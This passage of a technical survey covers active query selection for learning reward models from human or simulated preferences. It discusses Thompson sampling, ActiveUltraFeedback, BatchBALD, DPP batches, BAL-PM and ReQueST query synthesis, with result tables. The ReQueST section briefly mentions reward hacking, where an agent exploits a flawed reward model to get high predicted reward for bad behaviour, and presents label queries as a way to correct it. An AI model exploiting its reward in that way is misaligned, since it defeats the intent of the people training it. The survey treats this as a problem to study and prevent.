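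Double Thompson sampling can also miss a better question. Suppose the orders are linked, so that a is better than b exactly when d is better than c. Comparing c with d then gives the order of a and b with 95% reliability, because the larger reward gap between c and d makes mistakes rarer. That comparison is worth 0.45, but the method never selects it because neither c nor d could be the best response.

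Dwaracherla and colleagues tested the method with the small language model Gemini Nano on prompts from an Anthropic dataset. A reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro labelled pairs of responses, with enough noise that two labels for the same pair agreed only about 62% of the time. To measure performance, they used each learned reward model to choose the best of 100 new responses, then had the Gemini Pro model compare that choice with an ordinary response.

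Double Thompson sampling needed about 3,000 labels to match the performance that random pairs reached with 30,000. The variance score did very well at first but later fell far behind, possibly because it kept selecting pairs that were informative but did not help identify good responses. The test was well suited to double Thompson sampling because the method is designed for the decision being tested, which was picking the best of 100 responses from the same language model.

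AERO's rule for choosing pairs, which Singhal and colleagues adapted from *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024), uses Thompson sampling only for the first response. It picks the second by the variance of the predicted reward gap, which can bring back the problem with poor responses. In the unlinked example, the variance of the gap is 2.5 for a against c and 1 for a against b. The program would therefore compare a with c, even though a has at least an 88% chance of winning under every reward function. It would choose b instead if it used the variance of the predicted probability.

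### The variance score on an improving policy

Two years later, several of the same researchers got good results with the variance score. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma. For each prompt, the current policy wrote 16 responses, and the program sent the labeller the pair for which 100 reward heads had the highest prediction variance. After each batch of 64 labels, the program updated both the reward model and the policy.

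With fewer than 20,000 labels, the system matched a conventional pipeline that used 200,000. That pipeline collected all its labels on responses from the original model, then trained a reward model, then trained the policy. The tenfold reduction in labels therefore comes from better queries, continual updates, and a change to the training rule that prevented the policy from collapsing. Asghari and colleagues also ran the continually updated system with random pairs from the same 16 responses. It did much better than the conventional pipeline but not as well as the full system, so query selection explains only part of the reduction.

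They also predict that one million labels would match a billion used conventionally. This prediction extends fitted curves far beyond the data, by a factor of 5,000 for the conventional pipeline. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied all the labels and also judged the final policies, so the experiment does not show how many human labels the method would save.

The variance score may have done better in 2026 because the policy wrote fewer poor responses as it learned, which kept the questions closer to the decisions that mattered. In the 2024 experiment, the responses always came from the same unimproved model, so there were always poor ones to ask about. Asghari and colleagues did not test double Thompson sampling in the new system, so this explanation is untested.

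### ActiveUltraFeedback

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, compared nine ways of choosing pairs on about 60,000 prompts. For each prompt, they generated responses with 30 language models that ranged from half a billion to 671 billion parameters. An ensemble of 20 small heads on a frozen reward model predicted the reward of every response. The heads' average, plus or minus one or two standard deviations, gave an upper and a lower bound. The highest plausible probability that response a beats response b is then

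upper bound = 1 / (1 + e^(−(upper(a) − lower(b))))

The lower bound swaps "upper" and "lower". The labeller was Qwen 3, a large language model with 235 billion parameters. It scored responses for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following, and the response with the higher average won. The program retrained the heads after every 64 prompts.

Four of the rules do not use the ensemble:

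- Random takes any two responses.
- UltraFeedback has the labeller score four random responses, then pairs the best with one of the others.
- MaxMin has it score all 30 and pairs the best with the worst.
- DeltaQwen always declares the response of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters better than that of one with 0.6 billion, without asking the labeller.

The other five use the predicted rewards and need only one comparison per prompt:

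- InfoMax takes the pair with the widest gap between the upper and lower bounds on the probability.
- Double Thompson sampling draws a random reward for each response between its bounds and takes the top one, then repeats the draw to find a different winner.
- MaxMinLCB takes the response with the best worst-case chance against any rival, and pairs it with its most dangerous rival.
- Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) pairs the best response in one random draw with the worst in another.
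- DeltaUCB takes the pair with the highest upper bound.

Two new methods, DRTS and DeltaUCB, aim to select response pairs with a large difference in quality. They build on Geng and colleagues' delta learning hypothesis that the quality difference within a pair matters more for training than how good the responses are.

Melikidze and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter language model on each finished dataset with DPO, which trains directly on comparisons, and tested it on four benchmarks for mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general quality. They also trained a new reward model on each dataset and tested it on RewardBench 2, which measures whether a reward model prefers good responses. The table shows the improvement over the starting model and the labeller's average scores (out of 5) for the preferred and rejected responses.

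| Rule | Fine-tuned model | Reward model | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.036 | 0.287 | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| MaxMin | 0.111 | 0.318 | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| DeltaQwen | 0.137 | 0.100 | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| InfoMax | 0.016 | 0.297 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| MaxMinLCB | 0.016 | 0.230 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
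| DRTS | 0.127 | 0.312 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.339 | 4.7 | 2.1 |

Double Thompson sampling found excellent responses, as intended, but fine-tuning on its pairs improved the model less than fine-tuning on random pairs. With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs gave a better fine-tuned model than 60,000 pairs chosen at random, by the UltraFeedback rule, or by any of the three older ensemble methods. The headline result that one sixth of the labels is enough comes from this comparison. Reward models gained much less, needing about 40,000 selected pairs to match the original UltraFeedback dataset.

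The results for reward models are also weaker over repeated runs. Across five random seeds, the average improvement was 0.277 with DRTS and 0.282 with DeltaUCB, about the same as in the single run with random pairs. For fine-tuning, the averages were 0.114 and 0.101, still more than twice the random result.

Even that advantage depends on the training algorithm. When Melikidze and colleagues replaced DPO with IPO, another method that trains on comparisons, random pairs gave an improvement of 0.123 and DRTS gave 0.158. With a third method, SimPO, the figures were 0.166 and 0.181, a difference about as large as the variation between seeds. Random pairs with SimPO did better than DRTS with DPO, so changing the training algorithm helped more than choosing better pairs.

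The method also needs weak responses to reject. Restricting the pool to the 15 largest models cut DRTS's improvement with DPO from 0.112 to 0.017. With a pool of the five largest and five smallest models, the improvement was 0.090. Sampling every response from one strong model may not produce such large gaps in quality.

### Why a good training pair can be a poor question

A reward model that already gives one response a 99% chance of being preferred learns almost nothing when the labeller confirms it. DPO can still use the pair, because it raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. Both changes help if the rejected response is bad, but if both responses are excellent, DPO makes one of them less likely. Melikidze and colleagues argue that such close comparisons also give a weaker and noisier training signal.

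A reward model has to judge whatever the policy writes. As the policy improves, its responses become more alike in quality, and a reward model trained only on pairs with wide gaps in quality may not be able to rank them. The table gives some evidence that reward models and DPO differ in which queries help them. InfoMax was nearly useless for DPO but slightly better than random for reward models, whereas DeltaQwen was the best rule for DPO and by far the worst for reward models. Melikidze and colleagues attribute DeltaQwen's failure to a lack of variety, since it always compares the same two models.

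DeltaQwen achieved the best DPO result without any labels from the labeller, so some of the gain from DRTS may come from the choice of pairs and not from the labeller's answers. If the ensemble can predict which response will win, it could label the pair without the labeller. The one-sixth result is better evidence about which pairs make good training data than about which answers are worth collecting. A control in which the ensemble labelled the DRTS pairs would show how much the labeller's answers contributed.

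Asghari and colleagues select pairs separately for labelling and for updating the policy. They ask humans to label the most uncertain pairs, because those labels improve the reward model most. They also update the policy on pairs that combine the highest-rated response with the lowest-rated one. These pairs provide clear contrasts without needing human labels, since the updates use the reward model's own predictions.

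### Whether the labels transfer to new tasks

A score tied to today's decision can serve the agent poorly if it later faces a different one, such as the choice between behaviours C and D, which depends on query 2. Suppose the program can request three labels. Using the score based on return differences, it requests all three for query 1, which raises the expected value of the choice between A and B to 0.993, but the expected value of the choice between C and D is only 0.5. Selecting queries by information gain includes both at least once and gives an expected value of 0.95 for either choice. Information gain therefore does better overall if there is more than about a 9% chance that the agent will face C and D instead.

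Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that their method "might not be best for learning a reward model that generalizes well", because it aims at a good policy in one environment. They suggest averaging over a range of environments. Prediction-oriented information gain could also do this if its targets came from many tasks. Both approaches require someone to specify which tasks are likely.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* provides indirect evidence for the objection. Double Thompson sampling concentrates on the best responses, and reward models trained on the pairs it selected scored worse on RewardBench 2 than those trained on random pairs for three of the four prompt collections, and about the same for the fourth. RewardBench 2 tests a much broader range of judgements than the choice among the top few responses to each prompt. Double Thompson sampling did best in the experiment by Dwaracherla and colleagues,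 where the final task was exactly that choice.

Aiming for an accurate reward function does not guarantee transfer either. Wilde and colleagues found that the cost of the learned path predicted a robot's behaviour in new driving scenarios better than the accuracy of the learned weights. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that learning about situations the current policy may never reach can waste queries, but a later policy might reach them. None of these experiments trained a reward model on queries chosen to improve decisions in one task and then measured how well it guided a policy in another.

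## Choosing from a pool, one query or a batch at a time

In pool-based selection, a program chooses which existing clips or texts a human will compare. It can choose only among the queries that this pool allows, however good the score it uses to rank them. In some experiments, changing the pool has made more difference than changing the score.

### Where the candidates come from

The pool may hold recordings of past behaviour, fresh samples from the current policy, or several language-model responses to each prompt. N items give N(N−1)/2 possible pairs, so a thousand clips give 499,500. Labellers usually compare responses to the same prompt, which keeps the number down, since ten responses give only 45 pairs.

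In each round of their experiments, Shen and colleagues drew 500 prompts with ten responses each, which makes 22,500 pairs of responses to the same prompt. When they also allowed comparisons between responses to different prompts, the 5,000 responses made about 12.5 million pairs. In both cases they scored a random sample of 20,000 pairs.

Sampling like this loses little. The best of 20,000 random candidates is, on average, in the top 0.005% of the pool, and a sample of just 500 has a 99.3% chance of including one from the top 1%. Shen and colleagues found that the number of candidates hardly affected any of their methods. Shin and colleagues point out that the search can also stop at any time, so the program can score random pairs until it reaches its time limit and then take the best one so far.

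The contents of the pool seem to matter more than its size. Comparisons across prompts made learning more efficient in most of the tests by Shen and colleagues, whichever score they used, and helped uncertainty sampling most. (A reward model supplied the labels, though, and people may find it odd to judge whether a recipe is better than a poem.)

### Asking about recorded behaviour

Shin and colleagues work entirely from recordings. Their program cuts clips from a log, scores random pairs by ensemble votes or information gain, and shows the best pair to a person. After the last label, it uses the reward model to assign a reward to every recorded step, and an offline algorithm trains a policy on the log with these rewards. Nobody has to run a robot or build a simulator to produce the queries, which is an advantage where trial and error would be dangerous.

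They first screened 17 datasets and kept the five on which training with a trivial reward, such as a constant, lost at least 20% of the possible improvement. The table shows how the resulting policies performed when an error-free simulated labeller answered the queries. A score of 100 matches a policy trained on the true reward, and 0 matches random actions.

| Task | Random queries | Ensemble votes | Ensemble information gain |
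|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 |
| Two-legged running robot | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 |
| Kitchen robot | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 |

The small maze took only about 10 labels and the medium one about 15. I would not read much into the kitchen robot's normalised score of 158.8, because even the policy trained on the true reward scored only 0.3 there before normalisation, so a small absolute gain looks large.

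A pool only needs to contain the pieces of the desired behaviour, not a complete example, because the offline algorithm can join pieces of different recordings. In one test, the pool held only random trips between points in an open maze, with no complete lap, yet the program learned to circle the maze counter-clockwise from a person's comparisons of short clips. In another, a cart had to balance a pole. The pole was up and the cart in view for an average of 23 out of 200 steps in the random recordings, and for 111 steps under the learned policy.

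Shin and colleagues also ran a pilot in which six people each labelled 100 random pairs, and the program then selected from those pairs. On the medium maze, ensemble votes again did best, scoring 122.6 before normalisation, compared with 134.6 for the true reward. Pooling everyone's labels gave better results than using most individuals' labels alone, probably because 100 pairs leave little to choose from.

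### Why the top scores make a poor batch

Asking one query at a time means retraining after every label while the labellers wait, so most projects send out a batch. Filling the batch with the highest-scoring candidates ignores overlap between the answers. In the example with four reward functions, queries 1 and 2 each yield 0.714 bits, and asking both yields 1.43 bits, the sum of their scores. Putting query 1 to two people has the same summed score but yields only 0.88 bits, because the second answer mostly repeats the first.

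The information gain of a whole batch takes this into account:

joint gain = H(y₁, …, y_b) − Σ_i E_r[H(y_i | r)]

Here y₁ to y_b are the answers to the b queries. The sum of the individual scores has the same second term, but its first term is H(y₁) + … + H(y_b), which counts information shared between answers more than once.

Finding the batch with the highest joint gain would mean checking every possible batch, and 20,000 candidates form more than 10³⁶ batches of ten. Programs use greedy selection instead, starting with the best single query and repeatedly adding the one that most increases the joint gain until the batch is full.

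Greedy selection achieves at least 63% of the best possible joint gain if the objective is submodular, meaning that a query never adds more to a set than it would to any subset of it. Suppose the program has chosen some queries and their joint gain is still below that of the best batch of b queries. Adding the whole best batch would close this gap. Because returns diminish, the separate contributions of its b members sum to at least the gap, so at least one member would close 1/b of it or more, and the greedy choice does no worse. After b steps, at most (1 − 1/b)^b of the original gap is left, which is always below 37%.

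Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, prove that joint information gain is submodular if the answers are independent once the reward function is known. People's answers can violate this condition. Suppose some labellers always pick the left clip, and the model of the answers includes this habit. Showing a labeller two identical clips reveals nothing about the reward by itself, but it helps to identify whether they have the habit, which makes their other answers more informative. The query therefore adds information about the reward only when combined with other queries, so returns are not diminishing. The guarantee also assumes exact scores and a batch fixed in advance, and it covers information, not the value of information.

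### BatchBALD

BatchBALD is greedy selection by joint information gain. For comparisons, it would work as follows:

1. Sample M reward functions and compute the probability that each gives to either answer for every candidate.
2. Put the candidate with the highest individual gain in the batch.
3. Keep a table with the probability of every pattern of answers to the batch so far, under each sampled function.
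4. For each remaining candidate, multiply the table by that candidate's answer probabilities, average over the functions, and compute the joint gain.
5. Add the best candidate, update the table, and return to step 4 until the batch is full.

The table of answer patterns doubles in size with each comparison added to the batch. Kirsch and colleagues worked on images with ten or more possible labels, so they could list every pattern for only about the first four images in a batch, then switched to a random sample of patterns. With two answers per query, a program could list every pattern for 13 comparisons (8,192 patterns) with a similar amount of computation. *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov, 2023) offers an approximation that needs less computation for large batches.

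A small ensemble imposes a tighter limit, because M equally weighted functions carry only log₂ M bits of uncertainty, which is 2.3 bits for an ensemble of five. The answers to a handful of good queries would tell the five networks apart, and every further candidate would then seem nearly worthless. With 100 sampled functions, the limit is still only 6.6 bits. BatchBALD therefore can't sensibly fill a batch of several hundred comparisons from a few dozen samples.

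Kirsch and colleagues tripled a set of handwritten digits, adding a little noise to each copy. With batches of ten, choosing the images with the top scores was worse than choosing at random, whereas BatchBALD still worked well. On the original digits, BatchBALD reached 95% accuracy with a median of 200 labels, compared with 250 for the top scores, and it did almost as well as selecting one image at a time. On a harder set with letters, choosing the top scores was no better than choosing at random, even in batches of five.

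These are image classifiers, and BatchBALD has done less well on reward models. In a comparison by Shen and colleagues, D-optimal design outperformed BatchBALD and other methods. They suggest that a fully Bayesian treatment of the network is less robust than one that covers only the last layer.

They choose their own batches with a rougher shortcut. They imagine labelling the entire pool, calculate how much the determinant of the information matrix would change if each pair counted slightly less, and take the pairs with the largest effect. This favours pairs that are unusual in the pool but ignores overlap within the batch. Suppose 1,000 pairs have feature differences of (1, 0), two have (0, 1), and all have even odds. For a batch of two, the shortcut selects both copies of (0, 1), whose combined information matrix has determinant zero, although one pair of each kind would be far better.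 Their actual batches contained at least 125 pairs, which was probably large enough to include varied pairs.

### Determinants as a measure of variety

Bıyık, Anari and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes*, separate the score of a query from its similarity to others. A determinantal point process is a probability distribution over subsets that makes subsets of similar items unlikely. Write q_i for the score of candidate i and S_ij for the similarity of candidates i and j, which is 1 for identical candidates and close to 0 for very different ones. The entries of a matrix L are then

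L_ij = q_i S_ij q_j

and the probability of a batch is proportional to the determinant of the rows and columns of L that belong to it. For two queries, this is q₁²q₂²(1 − S₁₂²). Two candidates with a score of 1 and a similarity of 0.9 get 0.19. Replacing one of them with an unrelated candidate that scores only 0.7 raises the determinant to 0.49, so the weaker query is the better addition. Two exponents, which this formula leaves out, let the designer put more weight on the scores or on variety.

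The program can draw a batch at random from this distribution or look for the most probable one. Finding the most probable batch exactly is NP-hard, but Bıyık and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a batch of k queries whose probability is within a factor of e^k of the maximum. For their batches of 15, that factor is about 3.3 million, which amounts to about 2.7 for each of the 15 terms multiplied together in the determinant. Greedy selection has a weaker guarantee but was competitive in practice.

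The method also reserves part of each batch for exploration by repeating the procedure with equal scores for all candidates. Both parts take earlier batches into account to keep new queries distant from old ones. On four robot tasks with preference queries, the method was significantly better than four earlier batch methods in 15 of the 16 comparisons.

Similarity here usually means distance between features, which only roughly indicates whether the answers overlap. Two pairs of clips may look different and still test the same preference. BatchBALD measures the overlap between answers directly, but its accuracy depends on how well its sampled reward functions represent the posterior.

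### Spreading the labels over prompts

*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced BAL-PM, which encourages variety among the prompts and not among the answers. Its score has the form

score = information gain + β × H(labelled prompts plus the candidate's prompt)

where β sets the weight of the second term. A language model first turns every prompt into a list of features. The program estimates the entropy H from the distances between neighbouring prompts in this feature space, so a prompt in an empty region raises it more than one in a crowded region. After each choice, the new prompt counts as labelled, which makes similar prompts less attractive for the rest of the batch. The entropy term doesn't involve the reward model at all, so it still spreads out the queries when the ensemble's uncertainty estimates are poor.

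The 2024 tests used a pool of 92,858 human-labelled comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Compared with the baseline methods, BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels on held-out Reddit comparisons and 68% fewer on summaries of news articles. The news summaries were the less familiar kind of text, so the larger saving there is what one might expect if variety protects against distribution shift. Gleave and Irving had found no benefit from selection on what appears to be the same Reddit data, so the entropy term may have provided a benefit that disagreement alone did not. But the two set-ups differ in many other ways, and the BAL-PM tests measured the probability that the model gave to people's answers, not the quality of a policy trained on its rewards.

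*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) later tested a related strategy while training language models of up to seven billion parameters with DPO. It selected prompts by an entropy score, then filtered pairs by their predicted reward gap, and found little or no benefit over random sampling. The paper suggests that modern models already start with strong knowledge, and that fresh responses from the current policy form a pool rich enough for random pairs to be informative. This doesn't refute BAL-PM, which used a fixed pool and trained a reward model, but assuming that savings of a third or more would carry over to current practice is now risky.

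### Outliers that no model can learn

A varied batch can still be bad if the pool contains questions that the model cannot learn to answer. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested eight selection methods on four datasets, using five models that answer questions about photographs, and found little or no improvement over random choice. Neither larger starting sets nor a method designed to pick varied examples solved the problem.

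To find out why, they trained a model on the whole pool and tracked the probability it gave to each correct answer. For 25–30% of the examples in one dataset, this probability stayed low throughout training. Some of these questions required reading text in the image or knowing what a symbol stands for. Others were underspecified, such as "what is on the shelf?" when the shelf held several things. The selection methods picked a large proportion of these examples early on and turned to easier ones only as the hard ones ran out. Random choice picked the hard examples only as often as they occurred in the pool.

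Karamcheti and colleagues found that the sampled models disagreed about the outliers, so the estimated information gain was high. In theory it should be low, because every plausible model should be equally unsure of the answer. But the score assumes that one of the sampled models is roughly right, and here none was. A reward model too small to check proofs could go wrong in the same way on comparisons that depend on whether a long proof is correct.

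When Karamcheti and colleagues removed the least learnable half of the pool, selection became two to three times as efficient as random choice. Removing a quarter helped less, and removing a tenth less still. This is good evidence for the diagnosis, but the method isn't practical because finding the outliers required labels for the entire pool. They suggest training a classifier to recognise unlearnable examples, or updating the record of learnability after each round from the labels collected so far, but they tested neither. Discarding such queries would also be risky in reward learning, because people may care about the distinctions that a model fails to learn.

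### Behaviour the policy has left behind

When an agent learns by trial and error, its pool fills up with old attempts. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this explains why choosing queries by disagreement often does little better than choosing at random for simulated robots. They trained an agent to cross a square to a goal and found that both methods mostly selected clips of places the current policy no longer visited. Labels on these clips may have improved the reward model overall, but they gave the agent little help with what it was currently doing.

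Their remedy is to shrink the pool to roughly the ten most recent trajectories. The program picks pairs from these at random, with a single reward model and no uncertainty score. It also draws half of the experience used to update the agent from these trajectories, and cuts each labelled pair into many shorter ones to get more training data.

Hu and colleagues tested this on six locomotion and three manipulation tasks, with the same number of labels for every method. On all six locomotion tasks, choosing queries at random from a relevant pool did much better than two established methods that chose them from a stale pool by disagreement among three networks. Restricting the pool helped even without the other changes, although the full benefit also required training on recent experience. Methods that discard old experience, such as the one Christiano and colleagues used, avoid the problem of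 a stale pool but need far more trial and error.

Recency is a proxy for the value of information. It works when the behaviours that matter next resemble those of the current policy, and it can fail if the policy has abandoned a good behaviour. Suppose a few wrong labels make the reward model underrate a promising behaviour. The agent stops trying it, clips of it drop out of the pool, and no later query can correct the mistake. Hu and colleagues tested a partial safeguard, drawing 20% or 50% of queries from the agent's whole history, and it made performance worse. However, their simulated labeller always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, so the agent never had to recover from a wrong label.

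## Synthesising queries by optimisation

A pool contains only what somebody has already recorded or sampled. If one clip in a million would settle an important question about the reward, a pool of 20,000 clips has a 2% chance of containing one, and the pool would need about three million clips for a 95% chance. Query synthesis instead builds the clip with a program that treats the contents of the query as variables and adjusts them to raise the acquisition function.

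Reddy and colleagues illustrate the need for synthesising queries with the trolley problem, in which a train driver can stay on the current track or switch to another. One plausible reward function minimises the number of people harmed, while another forbids the driver from harming anyone by an active choice. The two agree whenever one of the tracks is empty or the current track has fewer people on it. If the training environment produces only such cases, labels cannot distinguish the two functions, however many are collected. The program has to construct a case in which both tracks have people on them and the current track has more.

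Some informative cases are dangerous to record. A reward model for driving, for example, has to give crashes a low reward, but a person can judge a hypothetical crash, so nobody has to cause a real one.

### Optimising a robot's controls

Sadigh and colleagues synthesised driving queries by searching over the car's movements. In a deterministic simulator, the starting position and the controls at each step determine everything the car does, so a program can treat the controls as variables, and every result obeys the simulator's physics. Two 50-step clips, with one steering value and one acceleration value per step, have 200 control values in total. The program simulates both clips, scores the pair, calculates how changing each value would affect the score, adjusts all the values slightly and repeats.

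Their acquisition function was volume removal. The slope of its sampled form, 2p̄(1 − p̄), with respect to any control u is

slope = 2(1 − 2p̄) × dp̄/du

This is zero whenever p̄ is 50%, so the search stops at the first even split it reaches, whether or not the answer would be informative.

The search also gets harder with more complicated robots. Bıyık and colleagues left the Fetch robot out of their tests of continuous optimisation because its large action space made the search impractical.

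### ReQueST

ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization), the method that Reddy and colleagues introduced, extends synthesis to neural reward models and to images. It can also work without a ready-made simulator, because it learns one:

1. Act at random in the training environment and train a generative model on the recordings. The model estimates how likely each starting state is, and how likely each next state is given the current state and action.
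2. Train an ensemble of four reward networks on a few labelled demonstrations.
3. For each of four acquisition functions, construct a trajectory that scores highly and that the generative model considers plausible.
4. Have a person label every step of these trajectories as good, unsafe or neutral. Retrain the ensemble and return to step 3 until the person is satisfied with its predictions.
5. Deploy an agent that uses the learned dynamics to plan ahead and picks the actions with the highest predicted reward.

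The labels are categories rather than comparisons, and each category has a fixed reward. In the navigation task, a good step is worth 1, a neutral one 0 and an unsafe one −10. If the ensemble gives a step a 60% chance of being good and a 10% chance of being unsafe, its predicted reward is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. The car-racing task uses 10, 0 and −1, so the same probabilities give 6 − 0.1 = 5.9.

Write τ for a trajectory, with states s₀, s₁, … and actions a₀, a₁, …. The generative model gives it a probability proportional to

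p(τ) ∝ p(s₀) × p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

and step 3 looks for the trajectory that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

J is the acquisition function and λ sets the weight on realism. A racing frame contains 12,288 numbers (64 × 64 pixels in three colour channels), which is a very large space to search, so an encoder network compresses each frame to 32 numbers. The program searches over those, and a decoder turns the result back into an image.

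Building the queries never puts the agent in danger, but the random exploration in step 1 might. Reddy and colleagues point out that one generative model can be reused for many later tasks, so the exploration doesn't have to be repeated for each one. They add that safe expert demonstrations could replace the random data.

### Four scores for an imagined trajectory

Each round produces one trajectory for each of these scores:

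- Disagreement is the mean divergence among the four networks, averaged over the steps of the trajectory.
- High reward is the total predicted reward. Some behaviours with a high prediction will turn out to be bad, and their labels correct the reward model before an agent can exploit the mistake.
- Low reward is the same total with its sign reversed. It produces examples of what the reward model considers unsafe.
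- Novelty is distance from the trajectories already labelled, whatever the predicted reward.

Reddy and colleagues call disagreement a proxy for the value of information, because the agent can improve only if its reward predictions improve. They call novelty a "naïve proxy" that helps in practice because neural networks estimate their own uncertainty poorly. High reward is "another useful heuristic", since preventing reward hacking (getting high predicted reward for bad behaviour) improves the agent. They include low reward because it adds unsafe examples to the training data, though they do not consider it a proxy for the value of information.

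A label can be more valuable for a behaviour with high predicted reward than for one with low predicted reward. Suppose an agent can choose a familiar behaviour worth 4 or an untried one with a predicted reward of 6. If there is a 10% chance that the untried behaviour is really a crash worth −10, its expected value is 4.4, so the agent would choose it without a label. With a label, the agent gets 6 nine times out of ten and otherwise falls back on the familiar behaviour, for an average of 5.8. The label is therefore worth 1.4, even if all four networks predict 6 and the disagreement score is zero. If a third behaviour has a predicted reward of −10 and a 10% chance of really being worth 0, the agent would not choose it either way, so its label is worth nothing to this decision.

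### How realistic an imagined trajectory should be

The constant λ sets the trade-off between informativeness and realism. Suppose trajectory A has a disagreement score of 1.0 and a log-probability of −30, while trajectory B has a disagreement score of 0.7 and a log-probability of −5. With λ = 0.01, A's total is 0.70 and B's is 0.65, so the program shows A. With λ = 0.1, A's total is −2.0 and B's is 0.2, so it shows B. The ranking switches at λ = 0.012.

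Reddy and colleagues tried values of λ between two extremes. With λ = 0, the search ignores the probability, and consecutive states need not follow from one another. At the other extreme, which they label λ = ∞, the search optimises only the starting state and the actions. The dynamics model computes the later states, so every trajectory is feasible according to that model.

The best setting depended on the task:

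- In classifying handwritten digits, an intermediate value worked best.
- In a navigation task, where an agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap, λ = 0 worked and λ = ∞ did not. These were the only two settings tried, and the task was built as a check in which this result was expected.
- In a car-racing game, feasible trajectories worked best. With free optimisation, the clips were incomprehensible even when λ was high.

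For the racing game, Reddy and colleagues had to restrict the search further. They started every clip from a real recorded frame and optimised only the actions and the weights on the possible outcomes that the dynamics model predicted.

Their explanation is that unrealistic queries help when the agent will meet situations that its training environment never produced. The digits and navigation tasks had such a shift by design, but the racing task did not. λ is therefore hard to set in advance, because its best value depends on how much the deployment environment differs from the training environment, which the designer may not know.

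Simulated labellers probably made low values of λ look better than they are. The digit labeller, for instance, was a program that gave each image the label of the most similar known examples. It would return a digit for any grey smudge, but a person might not know what to answer.

### What the simulated tests found

Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two methods that collect real trajectories in the training environment. One follows the policy that looks best under the current reward model, and the other acts at random. Simulated labellers answered every query, and each result is an average over three random seeds.

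ReQueST did at least twice as well as these alternatives by the end of training. On the navigation task, its agent never entered the trap, while agents trained on real trajectories did so 75% of the time. But the agent started near the goal side of the map in training and in the opposite corner, beside the trap, in the test. Agents that collected their own queries almost never came near the trap during training, so nobody could label it. Reddy and colleagues call these agents' failure unsurprising. The digit task also used different data for training and testing, with images of 5 to 9 for training and 0 to 4 for testing. The generative model had seen all ten digits, so ReQueST could generate queries about the missing ones, which the alternative could not.

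A better test of the acquisition functions is to compare ReQueST with a baseline that samples at random from the same generative model. In that comparison, ReQueST did much better on car racing, but on the other two tasks it mainly learned faster. Much of its lead over real trajectories on those two tasks therefore came from generating situations that the real trajectories lacked, and less from optimising the acquisition scores.

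When Reddy and colleagues removed the distribution shift by testing in the training environment, ReQueST performed about the same as querying on real trajectories, or worse, in the digits and navigation tasks. Real trajectories already showed the states that mattered, so labels on imagined ones were partly wasted. But in car racing, ReQueST did better even without a shift in starting states, because the real trajectories were repetitive and rarely left the road, which gave the reward model few unsafe examples.

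They also removed each score in turn. Without disagreement, performance fell on digits and navigation, whereas removing any other single score made no difference on navigation. Novelty helped on digits at first but later wasted labels, because images that were far apart by the encoder's measure often showed the same digit. (High and low reward do not apply to digits, where each task is a single classification.)

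In car racing, removing the low-reward score hurt performance the most, although it is the only one of the four scores that Reddy and colleagues explicitly decline to call a proxy for the value of information. Unsafe states were rare in the data, and the queries this score produced showed the car leaving the road as quickly as possible. A neural network needs enough examples of each category to learn the boundary between them, and calculating how one answer would change one decision does not account for this. With three seeds, small differences between the ablations mean little, but this result has a plausible mechanism.

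### Why an optimiser puts more strain on a score

Every acquisition function gives some queries the wrong score. Suppose one clip in a million is a glitch that scores very high but has no value as a query. A program that picks from 20,000 random clips can select a glitch only if the pool contains one, which happens 2% of the time. An optimiser isn't limited to a pool. If it can find a one-in-a-million clip that is informative, it can also find a one-in-a-million clip whose score is wrong, and it will return whichever scores higher.

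Whether this does harm depends on what the error is about. Maximising predicted reward can expose mistakes in the reward model, which labels can then correct. In the navigation task, the demonstrations moved up and to the right towards the goal, and the reward model predicted even higher reward further in that direction, so the first queries synthesised for high predicted reward were in the far corner. After the simulated labeller marked them neutral, later queries moved to the real goal. An agent trained on the uncorrected model would have headed for the corner.

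Errors in the disagreement score are less useful. With four networks and three categories, that score can't exceed 1.5 bits, and a query reaches this maximum when two networks are certain of one category, a third is certain of another, and the fourth is certain of the last. The existing labels keep the networks' predictions similar on realistic images, but on an image unlike any in the data, the predictions depend largely on the networks' random starting weights and may differ widely. A label resolves the disagreement on that image, but the search can find endless other strange images, and the agent may never see any of them.

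Novelty has the same weakness, more obviously. In the racing game, the feasible trajectories that maximised novelty showed a stationary car, because most of the recorded cars were moving. With λ = 0, the search instead produced a clip of the white void beyond the edge of the map. Both clips are unlike the training data, but they provide little information about how to drive.

The realism term can fail too, because log p(τ) comes from a neural network that has errors. A search that maximises it may find a nonsensical trajectory to which the generative model wrongly assigns high probability, and labels on the reward cannot correct the model's errors about the dynamics. Such errors may be why raising λ did not make the racing clips comprehensible, although Reddy and colleagues also found the original form of the problem hard to optimise.

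### ReQueST with human contractors

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) replaced the simulated labellers with people. Their agent saw a three-dimensional arena from a first-person view and had to eat up to three apples, one of them behind a gate. In one version of the task, the agent could fall off the edge. In the other, the distance between two blocks transmitted the reward to an ordinary learning agent, and touching either block counted as unsafe because it interfered with that signal.

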